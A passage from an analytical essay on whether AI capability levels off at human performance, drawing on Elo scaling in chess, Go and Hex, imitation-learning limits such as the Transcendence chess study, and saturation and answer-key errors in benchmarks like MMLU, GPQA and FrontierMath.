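The match between loss values and abilities is also open to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection about forecasts. As Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph, nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Any list of achievements arranged by date would line up with the loss in much the same way, because the loss fell over the same years, as did the price of computation. The list alone can't show that a loss of 0.76 made the open problems solvable, particularly as the model had also received a great deal of training after the first stage.

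Pachocki's interpretation may still be right. The models that followed GPT-4 had almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning could build on GPT-4's ability to reason in writing. A low enough loss might similarly have been necessary but not sufficient for the mathematical results. Researchers could test this by giving the same reinforcement learning to pretrained models with losses of, for example, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.76, and comparing the problems they could solve. If the model with the highest loss caught up after enough training, the loss would have affected only how quickly the ability appeared. If it levelled off far below the others, its loss would have set a limit that reinforcement learning could not remove.

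The expectation that new abilities would appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 was at least published before OpenAI reported a model in that range. But it doesn't specify which abilities, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. A stricter forecast would specify the score that a model with a loss of 0.70 should reach on a particular set of unsolved problems, and the amount of reinforcement learning it should have had by then.

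## Go and chess: playing strength from self-play and from human games

Board games have a human baseline, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves lack. Strength in chess or Go is the ability to win, and one rating scale runs from beginners past the world champion to the strongest programs.

The usual scale is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who developed it for chess. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, then i's expected score against j, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

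E = 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player rated 1,700 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, against one rated 1,500, which means about 76 points from 100 games. Each additional 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten.

Human chess players vary widely in strength. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at an Elo rating of about 800, the average player at 1,500 and a professional at 2,200. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Under the Elo formula, the average player would score about one point in 2,850 games against Carlsen.

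Elo ratings from separate groups of players are comparable only if the groups have opponents in common. The Elo formula also assumes that players can be ranked in a consistent order of strength. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where Elo ratings are useless, because every choice beats one rival and loses to another.

### Decades in the human range

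The first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about beginner level. Programs passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902, so they took about 49 years to cross the human range. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts points out that winning one match does not establish a higher rating. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558. By these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year inside the human range and 47 a year above it.

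The ratings from the 1950s are little more than guesses, and starting later changes the comparison. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1,631, according to the forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Programs gained 58 points a year from then until 2006, so progress was somewhat faster before they passed people than after. They kept improving, though, and the best program of 2020 was rated almost 700 points above Carlsen's peak.

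*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human players. Programs were already better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

Both histories follow the best program of each year, so they combine the effects of faster computers and new methods. The training curve of a single program is a cleaner test.

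### Self-play past the champion

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop in which the program plays against itself:

1. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose.
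3. The network then trains to match the search's choices and to predict the actual winner.

A better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats. The first training run started from random moves and generated 4.9 million games in three days. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days. The ratings below come from a tournament held after the second run.

| Player | Elo | Result against people |
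|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | 3,055 | None |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | None |

A 4–1 score corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points, which puts a human champion's rating near 3,500. With only five games, this estimate could easily be off by a couple of hundred points.

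During the first run, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly. It passed AlphaGo Lee's rating after 36 hours, so it must have passed the human champion's a little earlier. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A lead of less than 600 rating points would produce that score less than one time in twenty. The match allowed more thinking time than the tests used to plot the ratings, but the program had clearly improved a lot more after overtaking the best human players.

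Its opening play developed in a similar way. After 47 hours, its favourite corner sequence was one that professionals also use. Later it found a variation unknown to them and preferred that. The program learned much of what human players know, but in an unusual order. It understood "ladders", a pattern of captures that beginners learn early, only much later in training.

The program's final rating is less certain than the fact that it passed human level. Ratings based only on games between related programs can be unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. But only programs have played at a rating of 5,000, and nobody knows exactly how a human champion would score against them.

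Search also accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's rating. Without it, the network's rating was more than 2,100 points lower, below both the champion's line and AlphaGo Fan. Testing only the network without search would therefore have placed AlphaGo Zero within the human range. A language model's loss similarly leaves out what the model can do by reasoning in writing.

DeepMind then generalised the method in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) plots AlphaZero's rating against training steps and marks the rating of a leading program in each game. AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours, the shogi program Elmo in under two and AlphaGo Lee after eight. These times were short partly because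 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. Chess and shogi programs had already beaten human champions, so AlphaZero probably passed the best human players of those games even sooner.

The 2016 version of Stockfish judged positions by features that grandmasters had designed, and it played better than grandmasters by applying those features to about 70 million positions a second. This is evidence against the claim in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks* that a system cannot surpass human expertise when people supply its prior knowledge.

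### Strength as a power of compute

Jones measured how playing strength depends on compute in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had each version play 1,024 games against every other version.

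Jones took the strongest version at each amount of compute. On every board the best rating started at the level of random play, climbed in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, then levelled off at perfect play. While it was climbing, the rating rose about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three.

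A simple lottery gives the same odds. Suppose each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three. Jones suggests that a program's pool of strategies might similarly be proportional to its compute, but says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

Jones looked for sudden jumps, which might have marked the discovery of a key insight, and found none. The graphs do not show human players, but they follow a single steady slope from random to perfect play. People's ratings must fall somewhere between the two, so the slope did not bend at human level on these boards.

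Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same shape in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They describe each player by a strength γ, with Elo = 400 log₁₀ γ, so that a player's expected score is its share of the two players' combined strength. A straight line on a graph of Elo against the logarithm of compute then means that strength is a power of compute:

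γ ∝ C^0.55.

Strength grew as a power of compute, with the same exponent in both games. A program with ten times the compute is about 3.5 times as strong and has an expected score of 0.78 against the program with less. The exponent is less than half of what Jones's results imply for Hex, and Neumann and Gros cannot explain the difference. Strength also grew as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.88 and 0.87 in the two games.

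Neumann and Gros tested the networks on positions that a perfect or near-perfect solver had marked, and found that the loss did not predict how playing strength would grow with size. In games, researchers can measure strength directly instead of inferring it from loss.

### Where self-play curves flatten

In Connect Four, the line stayed straight until programs came within ten Elo points of a perfect player. Perfect play is a test ceiling in the strictest sense, because no player can exceed it. It is further away in larger games. On Jones's boards, each extra row and column added about 500 Elo points to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplied the compute needed to close it by seven.

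A less obvious limit on chess ratings is that draws between strong players compress the Elo scale, as Silver and colleagues note. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, for an expected score of 0.64, which equals a lead of only 100 Elo points. In shogi, its 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo equal a lead of about 400. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as experts believe, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who avoids losing mistakes. A curve of chess ratings could therefore flatten while the learner is still improving, because extra skill no longer wins more games.

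Network size also limits playing strength. Each of Jones's training runs eventually levelled off, small networks earlier than large ones. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also improved very little late in training, which Neumann and Gros take as a possible sign that the networks were too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. If the law from Connect Four and Pentago applied to Go and chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of compute. Neumann and Gros caution that the law may not apply, since Go and chess are far more complex and DeepMind used a different kind of network.

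In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros report that in checkers and the African game Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the networks had not stopped improving because they played perfectly. Both games end with few pieces on the board, so the same simple endings recur often in the training games. The largest Oware networks became better at judging these endings and worse at judging the openings, which matter far more. Someone who saw only these networks' ratings might have mistaken the peak for the limit of what can be learned about Oware.

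All these limits arose in programs that had never seen a human game. None of them has any particular connection to human ability.

### The same network trained on human moves

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server used largely by amateurs. It learned to predict the next human move and got 60% right in games it had not seen, more than any earlier system. Combined with the same kind of search, it was stronger at first than the self-play program, which had started from random moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours.

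The human-trained network played worse than the self-play network but predicted human moves better. On professional games, it chose the human move 54% of the time, against 49% for the self-play network.

The shared design makes this a good comparison of two ways of training, since the network could clearly represent much stronger play than it learned from the KGS games. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because Silver and colleagues trained one network on one collection of games and did not report how strength would have changed with more games, stronger players or a larger network. They write only that expert data "may impose a ceiling".

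Starting from human games did not prevent AlphaGo Master from surpassing human players. It then improved through self-play and beat professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 330 points higher, but Master also used hand-designed features, so its training on human games may not explain the difference.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a chess model built to choose the moves that people at a given level would choose, including their mistakes. Maia uses an AlphaZero-type network without search and learns from games on the website Lichess. Each version covers one rating band, such as 1,100 to 1,200 or 1,900 to 2,000. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that the versions for 1,100 and 1,900 predict moves much less accurately outside their own bands. A good imitator therefore learns the habits of the players in its training data,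 and there is no general "human level" for it to approach.

### Models that outplay their sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that learns by copying chess players can become better than the best of them. The models were language-model-style transformers trained only on Lichess games by players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500.

Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game record one character at a time. Its input never included the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues first rated Stockfish at three reduced strengths through games against Maia. To rate the models, they then had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at those strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

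| Highest rating in the training data | Approximate rating of the model at its best |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,450–1,500 |
| 1,300 | 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No higher than its sources |

A player at 1,450 has an expected score of 0.93 against one at 1,000, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. But it achieved this only at low temperature. Temperature, written τ, is a setting that changes how a model turns its probabilities into choices. If the model gives move m the probability p(m), it plays m with a probability proportional to

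p(m)^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, a model that predicts human moves plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time and otherwise blunder, each in a different way. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.6. At a sampling temperature of 1, it blunders 40% of the time, just as they do. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among the players, in which their individual mistakes cancel out.

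Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best source if every source is equally likely to have supplied any given move. The imitator's choices are then an average of the sources' choices, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best source's. The argument for a ceiling is therefore correct for this kind of copying, but it fails once the model picks the most likely move, which requires no new knowledge or further training.

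The gain came mostly from a few positions. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the model with the 1,000 cap, its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It chose Stockfish's best move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until one blunder decides the game.

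A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. If all three players in the example fell into the same trap 60% of the time, the low-temperature model would fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the model with the 1,500 cap failed. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 might play like a 1,500 player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. They found that players' moves varied less as the cap rose, which fits this explanation, but they could measure this only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and endgames.

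However, a simpler explanation could also account for all three models ending near 1,500. A small network that doesn't receive the board position as input may be unable to play much better than that, whatever it learns from. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations. If it still stopped near 1,500, the limit would come from the network rather than from the strength of the players in its training games.

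Averaging can give a model the best judgement its sources share, but not an idea they all lack. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A rating of 1,500 is about average for chess players, so the experiment also doesn't show how much a model would gain from averaging the games of world champions.

### Other ways past a teacher

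Abreu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, studied when a model can outperform the sources it learns from. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of this information, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common.

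This fails if the experts share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than every expert if the experts write mostly about what they know. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so the model hears mainly from the better source on each subject. For two experts a and b, the condition is that the average of

(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the text − b's share)

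over all questions is above zero. Each expert must tend to write more where they are the more reliable of the two.

The model can also combine facts when no single expert knows all of them. If the training text includes one expert's statement of the town where a person was born and another's statement of which country that town is in, the model may work out the person's country of birth, although neither expert could.

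Human writing has millions of authors with different errors and specialities, so all of these mechanisms could help a language model. How much they help depends on how varied the authors are and on what at least some of them know.

### An imitator with one weak teacher

The clearest evidence on where imitation levels off comes from cases with a single teacher. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained networks of many sizes to copy expert programs in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game from 1987. As compute grew, the loss on the expert's moves fell along a power law with a floor, and the score in the game rose as

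R = 1/(a·C^(−k) + b),

where a, b and k are fitted constants. If b is above zero, the score approaches 1/b however much compute the network gets.

In seven of the eight Atari games, the imitators reached the expert's score, and Tuyls and colleagues did not expect more compute to take them higher. In NetHack, the imitators learned from AutoAscend, a program with human-written rules that scores about 17,000 points. They improved steadily with scale, and the best scored at least 1.7 times as high as earlier neural networks, but none matched AutoAscend.

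An imitator that copied AutoAscend perfectly would level off at about 17,000 points, or 13% of the average human NetHack player's score of about 127,000. This limit would come from AutoAscend, since nothing about NetHack or neural networks stops a player at that score. Imitating a better player would raise the expected limit.

The chess models surpassed their sources but the Atari models did not, perhaps because a thousand different amateurs make many errors that cancel out, while one well-trained program makes few. To surpass a single teacher, researchers usually add another source of information. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Its method surpasses the expert partly because exploration also tends to raise the score in the games it uses, and it would lose that advantage in tasks where exploration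 doesn't help.

### From board games to other tasks

Go and chess show that the limit on imitation is separate from the limit on what networks can learn, though the argument for a ceiling treats them as one. Networks can represent play far above human level, and self-play curves do not bend as they pass human level. A model trained by imitation does have a limit, which depends on what the players it copies know, how varied their errors are, and how it chooses among their moves. That limit is at human level only when those players are human and the model has no way to find out which of their moves work.

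Quanta Magazine (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero had removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become". That is fair for Go, but Go has features that many tasks lack. The program was given the exact rules and could simulate the result of any move. Every game had an undisputed winner, which the program could determine with almost no computation. Its opponent was always as strong as it was, so the games never became too easy or too hard.

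Some other tasks come close to these conditions. A computer can check a formal proof, or run a program against tests, millions of times, and developers already use such checks in reinforcement learning for language models. Others are much further from them. A new drug may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it helps, a government can't rerun an economic policy from the same starting point, and readers disagree about which of two essays is better. In such tasks a learner may have to rely on human judgement for feedback, and the limits of that judgement could again constrain what it learns.

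Even a game with a fast simulator and a clear score can be too hard to learn by trial and error. When Tuyls and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023, reinforcement learning still scored far below the average human in NetHack, and below AutoAscend. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, hides much of it from the player and can last for many thousands of moves, so the final score gives little information about which decisions were good.

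## Human-written exams: MMLU, GPQA and FrontierMath

An older form of the claim, from before ChatGPT, is that progress slows once a system passes human performance. In the lecture *Why human-level performance*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for teaching machine learning, plots accuracy against the months or years a team spends on a task. Accuracy climbs quickly until it passes human level, then more slowly towards the best any system could do. That limit may be below 100% because, for example, some recordings are too noisy for anyone to transcribe.

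Ng gives two reasons for the slowdown. On tasks such as spotting a cat in a photograph, people are close to the best possible accuracy, so a system that outperforms them has few errors left to remove. Developers also lose tools that depend on people being better than the system. The draft textbook *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) lists three of these tools. People can label more training examples, they can explain how they got an answer that the system got wrong, and their error rate shows how much the system could still improve.

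Ng's two reasons explain why progress slows, but neither implies a ceiling. The first applies only to tasks that people do almost perfectly. The second is about how developers work, and it matters less where a program can check the answers, as in Go. Ng adds that the tools keep working wherever people are right and the system is wrong, even if the system is better on average. For example, a speech recogniser might beat people on noisy recordings but do worse on very fast speech, where people could still help improve it. A later lecture, *Surpassing human-level performance*, says only that the ways forward become less clear.

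Where the curve should bend depends on whose performance counts as human-level. In Ng's example of diagnosis from X-rays, an untrained person is wrong 15% of the time, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5% and a team of doctors 2%. Ng uses the team's 2%, since the lowest possible error rate can't be higher than that. A system with a 4% error rate would be more accurate than either individual doctor but could still learn from the team.

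ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into categories, seems to fit Ng's description. According to the AI Index (2019), an annual report on progress in AI, the first method to surpass human performance appeared in 2015, and later gains were gradual. But Northcutt and colleagues, cited in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), found label errors throughout widely used test sets, including ImageNet, and showed that the errors affect how models rank. A classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong, so accuracy would flatten below 100% even if classifiers kept getting better at recognising objects. The ImageNet curve alone therefore can't show how much of the slowdown came from the classifiers rather than the labels.

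### MMLU and its answer key

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers subjects from astronomy to international law. Random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. GPT-4o raised that to 88.7% the next year, and GPT-4.1 to 90.2% the year after. OpenAI's models gained 42.5 points in about three years, then 3.8 in the next two. The leading models from all companies have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and most companies no longer report their scores.

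About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score possible without cheating near 93%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar error rate, 6.7%, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. The limit is approximate because a good system will sometimes choose the answer in the key when a question has two defensible answers. Still, GPT-4 was only about 7 points below the limit and GPT-4.1 about 3, so GPT-4.1 made less than half as many avoidable errors as GPT-4.

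If models' scores on MMLU level off, the results can't show whether the cause is a limit in the test or a limit at human level. A panel of specialists, one for each subject, would face the same faulty questions and might well get about the same score as the models.

### Equal steps of ability on an S-shaped curve

Exam scores tend to flatten near the top even if every question is sound. The field that studies how people perform on tests, psychometrics, has a standard model of this called item response theory. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a test-taker gets a question right is

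P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The probability of a correct answer approaches d as ability increases without limit. The value of d is 1 for a sound question and close to 0 for one whose answer key is wrong.

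Suppose one such curve describes a whole exam, with a = 1 and no guessing, and ability rises in equal steps from the point where half the answers are right. In the last row of the table, 6.5% of the questions are faulty and the system never matches their answer keys.

| Steps of ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all questions sound | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Score, 6.5% of questions faulty | 47% | 68% | 82% | 89% | 92% |

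With sound questions, the first step adds 23 points and the fourth adds 3, although ability rises by the same amount each time. With faulty questions, all further steps together could add less than 2 points. Where the curve is steep depends on the difficulty of the questions. The formula does not include human performance, so a human reference group could fall anywhere on the curve.

Each model's ability can be estimated by solving the formula for ability, given its MMLU score. With a limit of 93.5%, GPT-4 is 2.50 steps above the midpoint, GPT-4o 2.92 and GPT-4.1 3.31, while GPT-3 is 0.12 steps below it. The last two gains in ability are almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.39 steps, although the gains in score shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5. But ability rose by 2.6 steps in the first three years and by only 0.8 in the next two. On this calculation the exam accounts for much of the flattening, but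 progress between these models also slowed to about half its earlier rate. That fits the nearly flat loss of OpenAI's models in the same years. None of these models had the long written reasoning that OpenAI was then adding to o1 and o3.

The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects to all calculations of this kind, including those behind indices that combine many tests. The equal steps come from the assumed curve, not the data. Another curve could fit the same scores and give steps of different sizes. The calculation therefore can't establish that ability rose steadily after GPT-4, only that a flattening score is no evidence against a steady rise.

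### GPQA: specialists in the middle of the scale

An exam on which specialists score well below full marks can separate the two explanations. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending over half an hour on average with full access to the web. People who had or were working towards doctorates in the subject got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in hindsight. If human ability set the limit, models' scores should level off near those of the specialists.

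Model scores levelled off much higher. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists three models from three companies between 94.7% and 95.5% in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A score of 95.5% is 189 correct answers out of 198, so one or two questions separate the leading models.

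These scores are usually compared with the specialists' 65%, which exaggerates the gap because that figure comes from the full set. A question entered the Diamond subset only if both specialists who checked it had answered correctly, so those specialists scored 100% on it by construction. Other specialists would probably also score above 65% on Diamond. But the models are still ahead if those other specialists would miss more than 5% of the questions, which seems a safe assumption given that specialists missed about a third of the full set.

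### FrontierMath: a wrong answer key and a fast crossing

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. They range from undergraduate exercises to research-level problems that can take a specialist days. A program checks the answers, which are typically large numbers or complicated expressions that are almost impossible to guess.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a competition in which about forty strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams. They had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Because the competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full test, Epoch AI adjusted for difficulty and estimated the human level at 30% to 50%.

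That range may overstate human performance, since the same adjustment would give o4-mini about 37%, and it had scored 19% on the full test. However, the time limit would have lowered the human scores. A team of five had about one person-hour per problem, and typical FrontierMath problems take a researcher several hours.

Models passed through the human range without slowing down. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best FrontierMath score as 2% at the start of 2025, 24% after the release of o3, and 40.7% at the end of the year. Todd (2026) reports a score of 94% by September 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and attributes the error partly to reading low scores on a linear scale. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much new ability as going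 from 10% to 20%, so progress looks slow at low scores as well as at high ones.

Part of the rise in 2026 came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) announced in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed 5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on the main set. The best score on the old version had been 50%, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

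Without the review, the faulty problems could have produced a convincing false plateau. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted every problem that any model had solved in any attempt and got 57%. It estimated that the models of the time would stay below 70% however often they tried, allowing for errors in at most 10% of the problems. Later corrections and removals affected 43% of the main set, leaving 57% sound. The two 57% figures may match partly by luck, since a model can sometimes recover the intended answer to a faulty question. But if most of the solved problems were sound, models had already solved nearly all the sound problems.

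People also took the uncorrected test. If the same share of their problems was faulty, the average team solved about a third of the valid problems instead of a fifth. That team would still have needed to solve almost three times as many to reach 94%.

FrontierMath is an exception to Ng's pattern, but it is consistent with the reasons for that pattern. Mathematicians given a few hours score far below the best possible score, so models that passed them still had many errors to remove. A program can also check the answers to problems like these, so developers don't depend on people to label each one.

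### Plateaus and leaks behind a high score

An exam can also hide a real plateau. Suppose one system stops improving at step 4 in the table above, and another continues to step 6. With 6.5% of the questions faulty, they score 91.8% and 93.3%. On an exam of 198 questions, chance typically moves such scores by about two points, so nobody could tell which system had stopped. GPQA shows that models weren't limited to the scores of the specialists who took it, but it can't rule out a limit somewhat above the difficulty of its hardest questions.

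A lower plateau is ambiguous in another way, because the remaining questions may be faulty or just too hard. Land and Bikel tried to distinguish these cases by looking at which models get each question wrong. They fitted the formula above to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions in total. For each question, they compared the fit with d = 1 to the fit with d = 0. If stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker ones, d = 0 fits better and the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 questions the method flagged most strongly, 95% had wrong labels.

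However, GPT-5.4 judged those labels, weighing the assessments of several other strong models. If all strong models shared a misconception, both the method and the judge would wrongly mark correct answers in the key as errors. Removing those questions would then erase evidence of a real limit in the models. Human checks guard against this, at least where people know the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. At that rate, a model that answered every physics question correctly would score about 84%.

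Contamination raises scores rather than capping them, because a model that has seen an exam's questions and answers in training can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, think this is probably one reason benchmarks saturate, along with real improvement. Contamination could lift a model's score above the human baseline with no gain in ability, so beating that baseline on a public exam is weaker evidence of ability than it looks.

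Errors in a benchmark's answer key help to detect contamination, because a capable model that hasn't seen the key should give different answers. Land and Bikel found a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) that matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have accidentally trained it on the test questions or tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

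On MMLU, the leading scores have stayed at or below the honest limit, which is evidence against models having memorised the whole answer key, but not against partial leaks. Most of FrontierMath's problems are private. OpenAI, which funded the test, has exclusive access to some of them, but that can't explain why an Anthropic model led in June 2026. Scores also rose when Epoch AI corrected errors in the FrontierMath answers, whereas models that had memorised the old answers would have lost marks.

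### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

An exam can also separate the leading models again by requiring consistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The main score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times.

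On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. This stricter rule magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy would get 16 in a row right 85% of the time, compared with 61% for a model with 97% accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score. Models with similar scores near the top of an ordinary exam are therefore not equally good.

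The 86% doesn't show that models are below human level. People got 90.8% on single tries, less than the best models, even though Kelly and colleagues had selected the questions to favour people. They kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had failed it, and a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its first question. They didn't measure people's consistency. A person with 90.8% accuracy whose errors were all independent would get 16 in a row right 21% of the time. If that person always gave the same answer to the same question, but made independent errors on the four variants, the figure would be 68%. It would reach 91% only if everyone who solved one variant also solved the other three.

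The scores also don't suggest that models have stopped improving. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the strict measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Because the questions target models' weak points, the results don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks.

The models' errors differ from people's. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People did best on visual questions and worst on those involving arithmetic and following rules, while models did the reverse. Extra reasoning time also helped models far less with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions and by 3 points on visual ones. Epoch AI found a similar weakness in an informal test for *RIP Classic Reasoning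 Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Leading models scored only about 40% when matching photographed furniture parts to steps in the assembly manual, which seems to take people well under half an hour.

These are the kind of examples Ng had in mind, where people are right and the system is wrong. People can still label pictures of half-hidden objects and explain how they counted them, so developers can use those labels and explanations to improve models that already outscore specialists on GPQA.

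## Measures with no top score: capability indices, task length and open mathematical problems

Flattening scores near the top of an exam are weak evidence about the models taking it. Researchers have therefore built scales that don't stop at 100%, either by combining many tests or by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. In late 2026, AI systems also solved famous mathematical problems that no person had solved, which allows a comparison with human experts without a scale.

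### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

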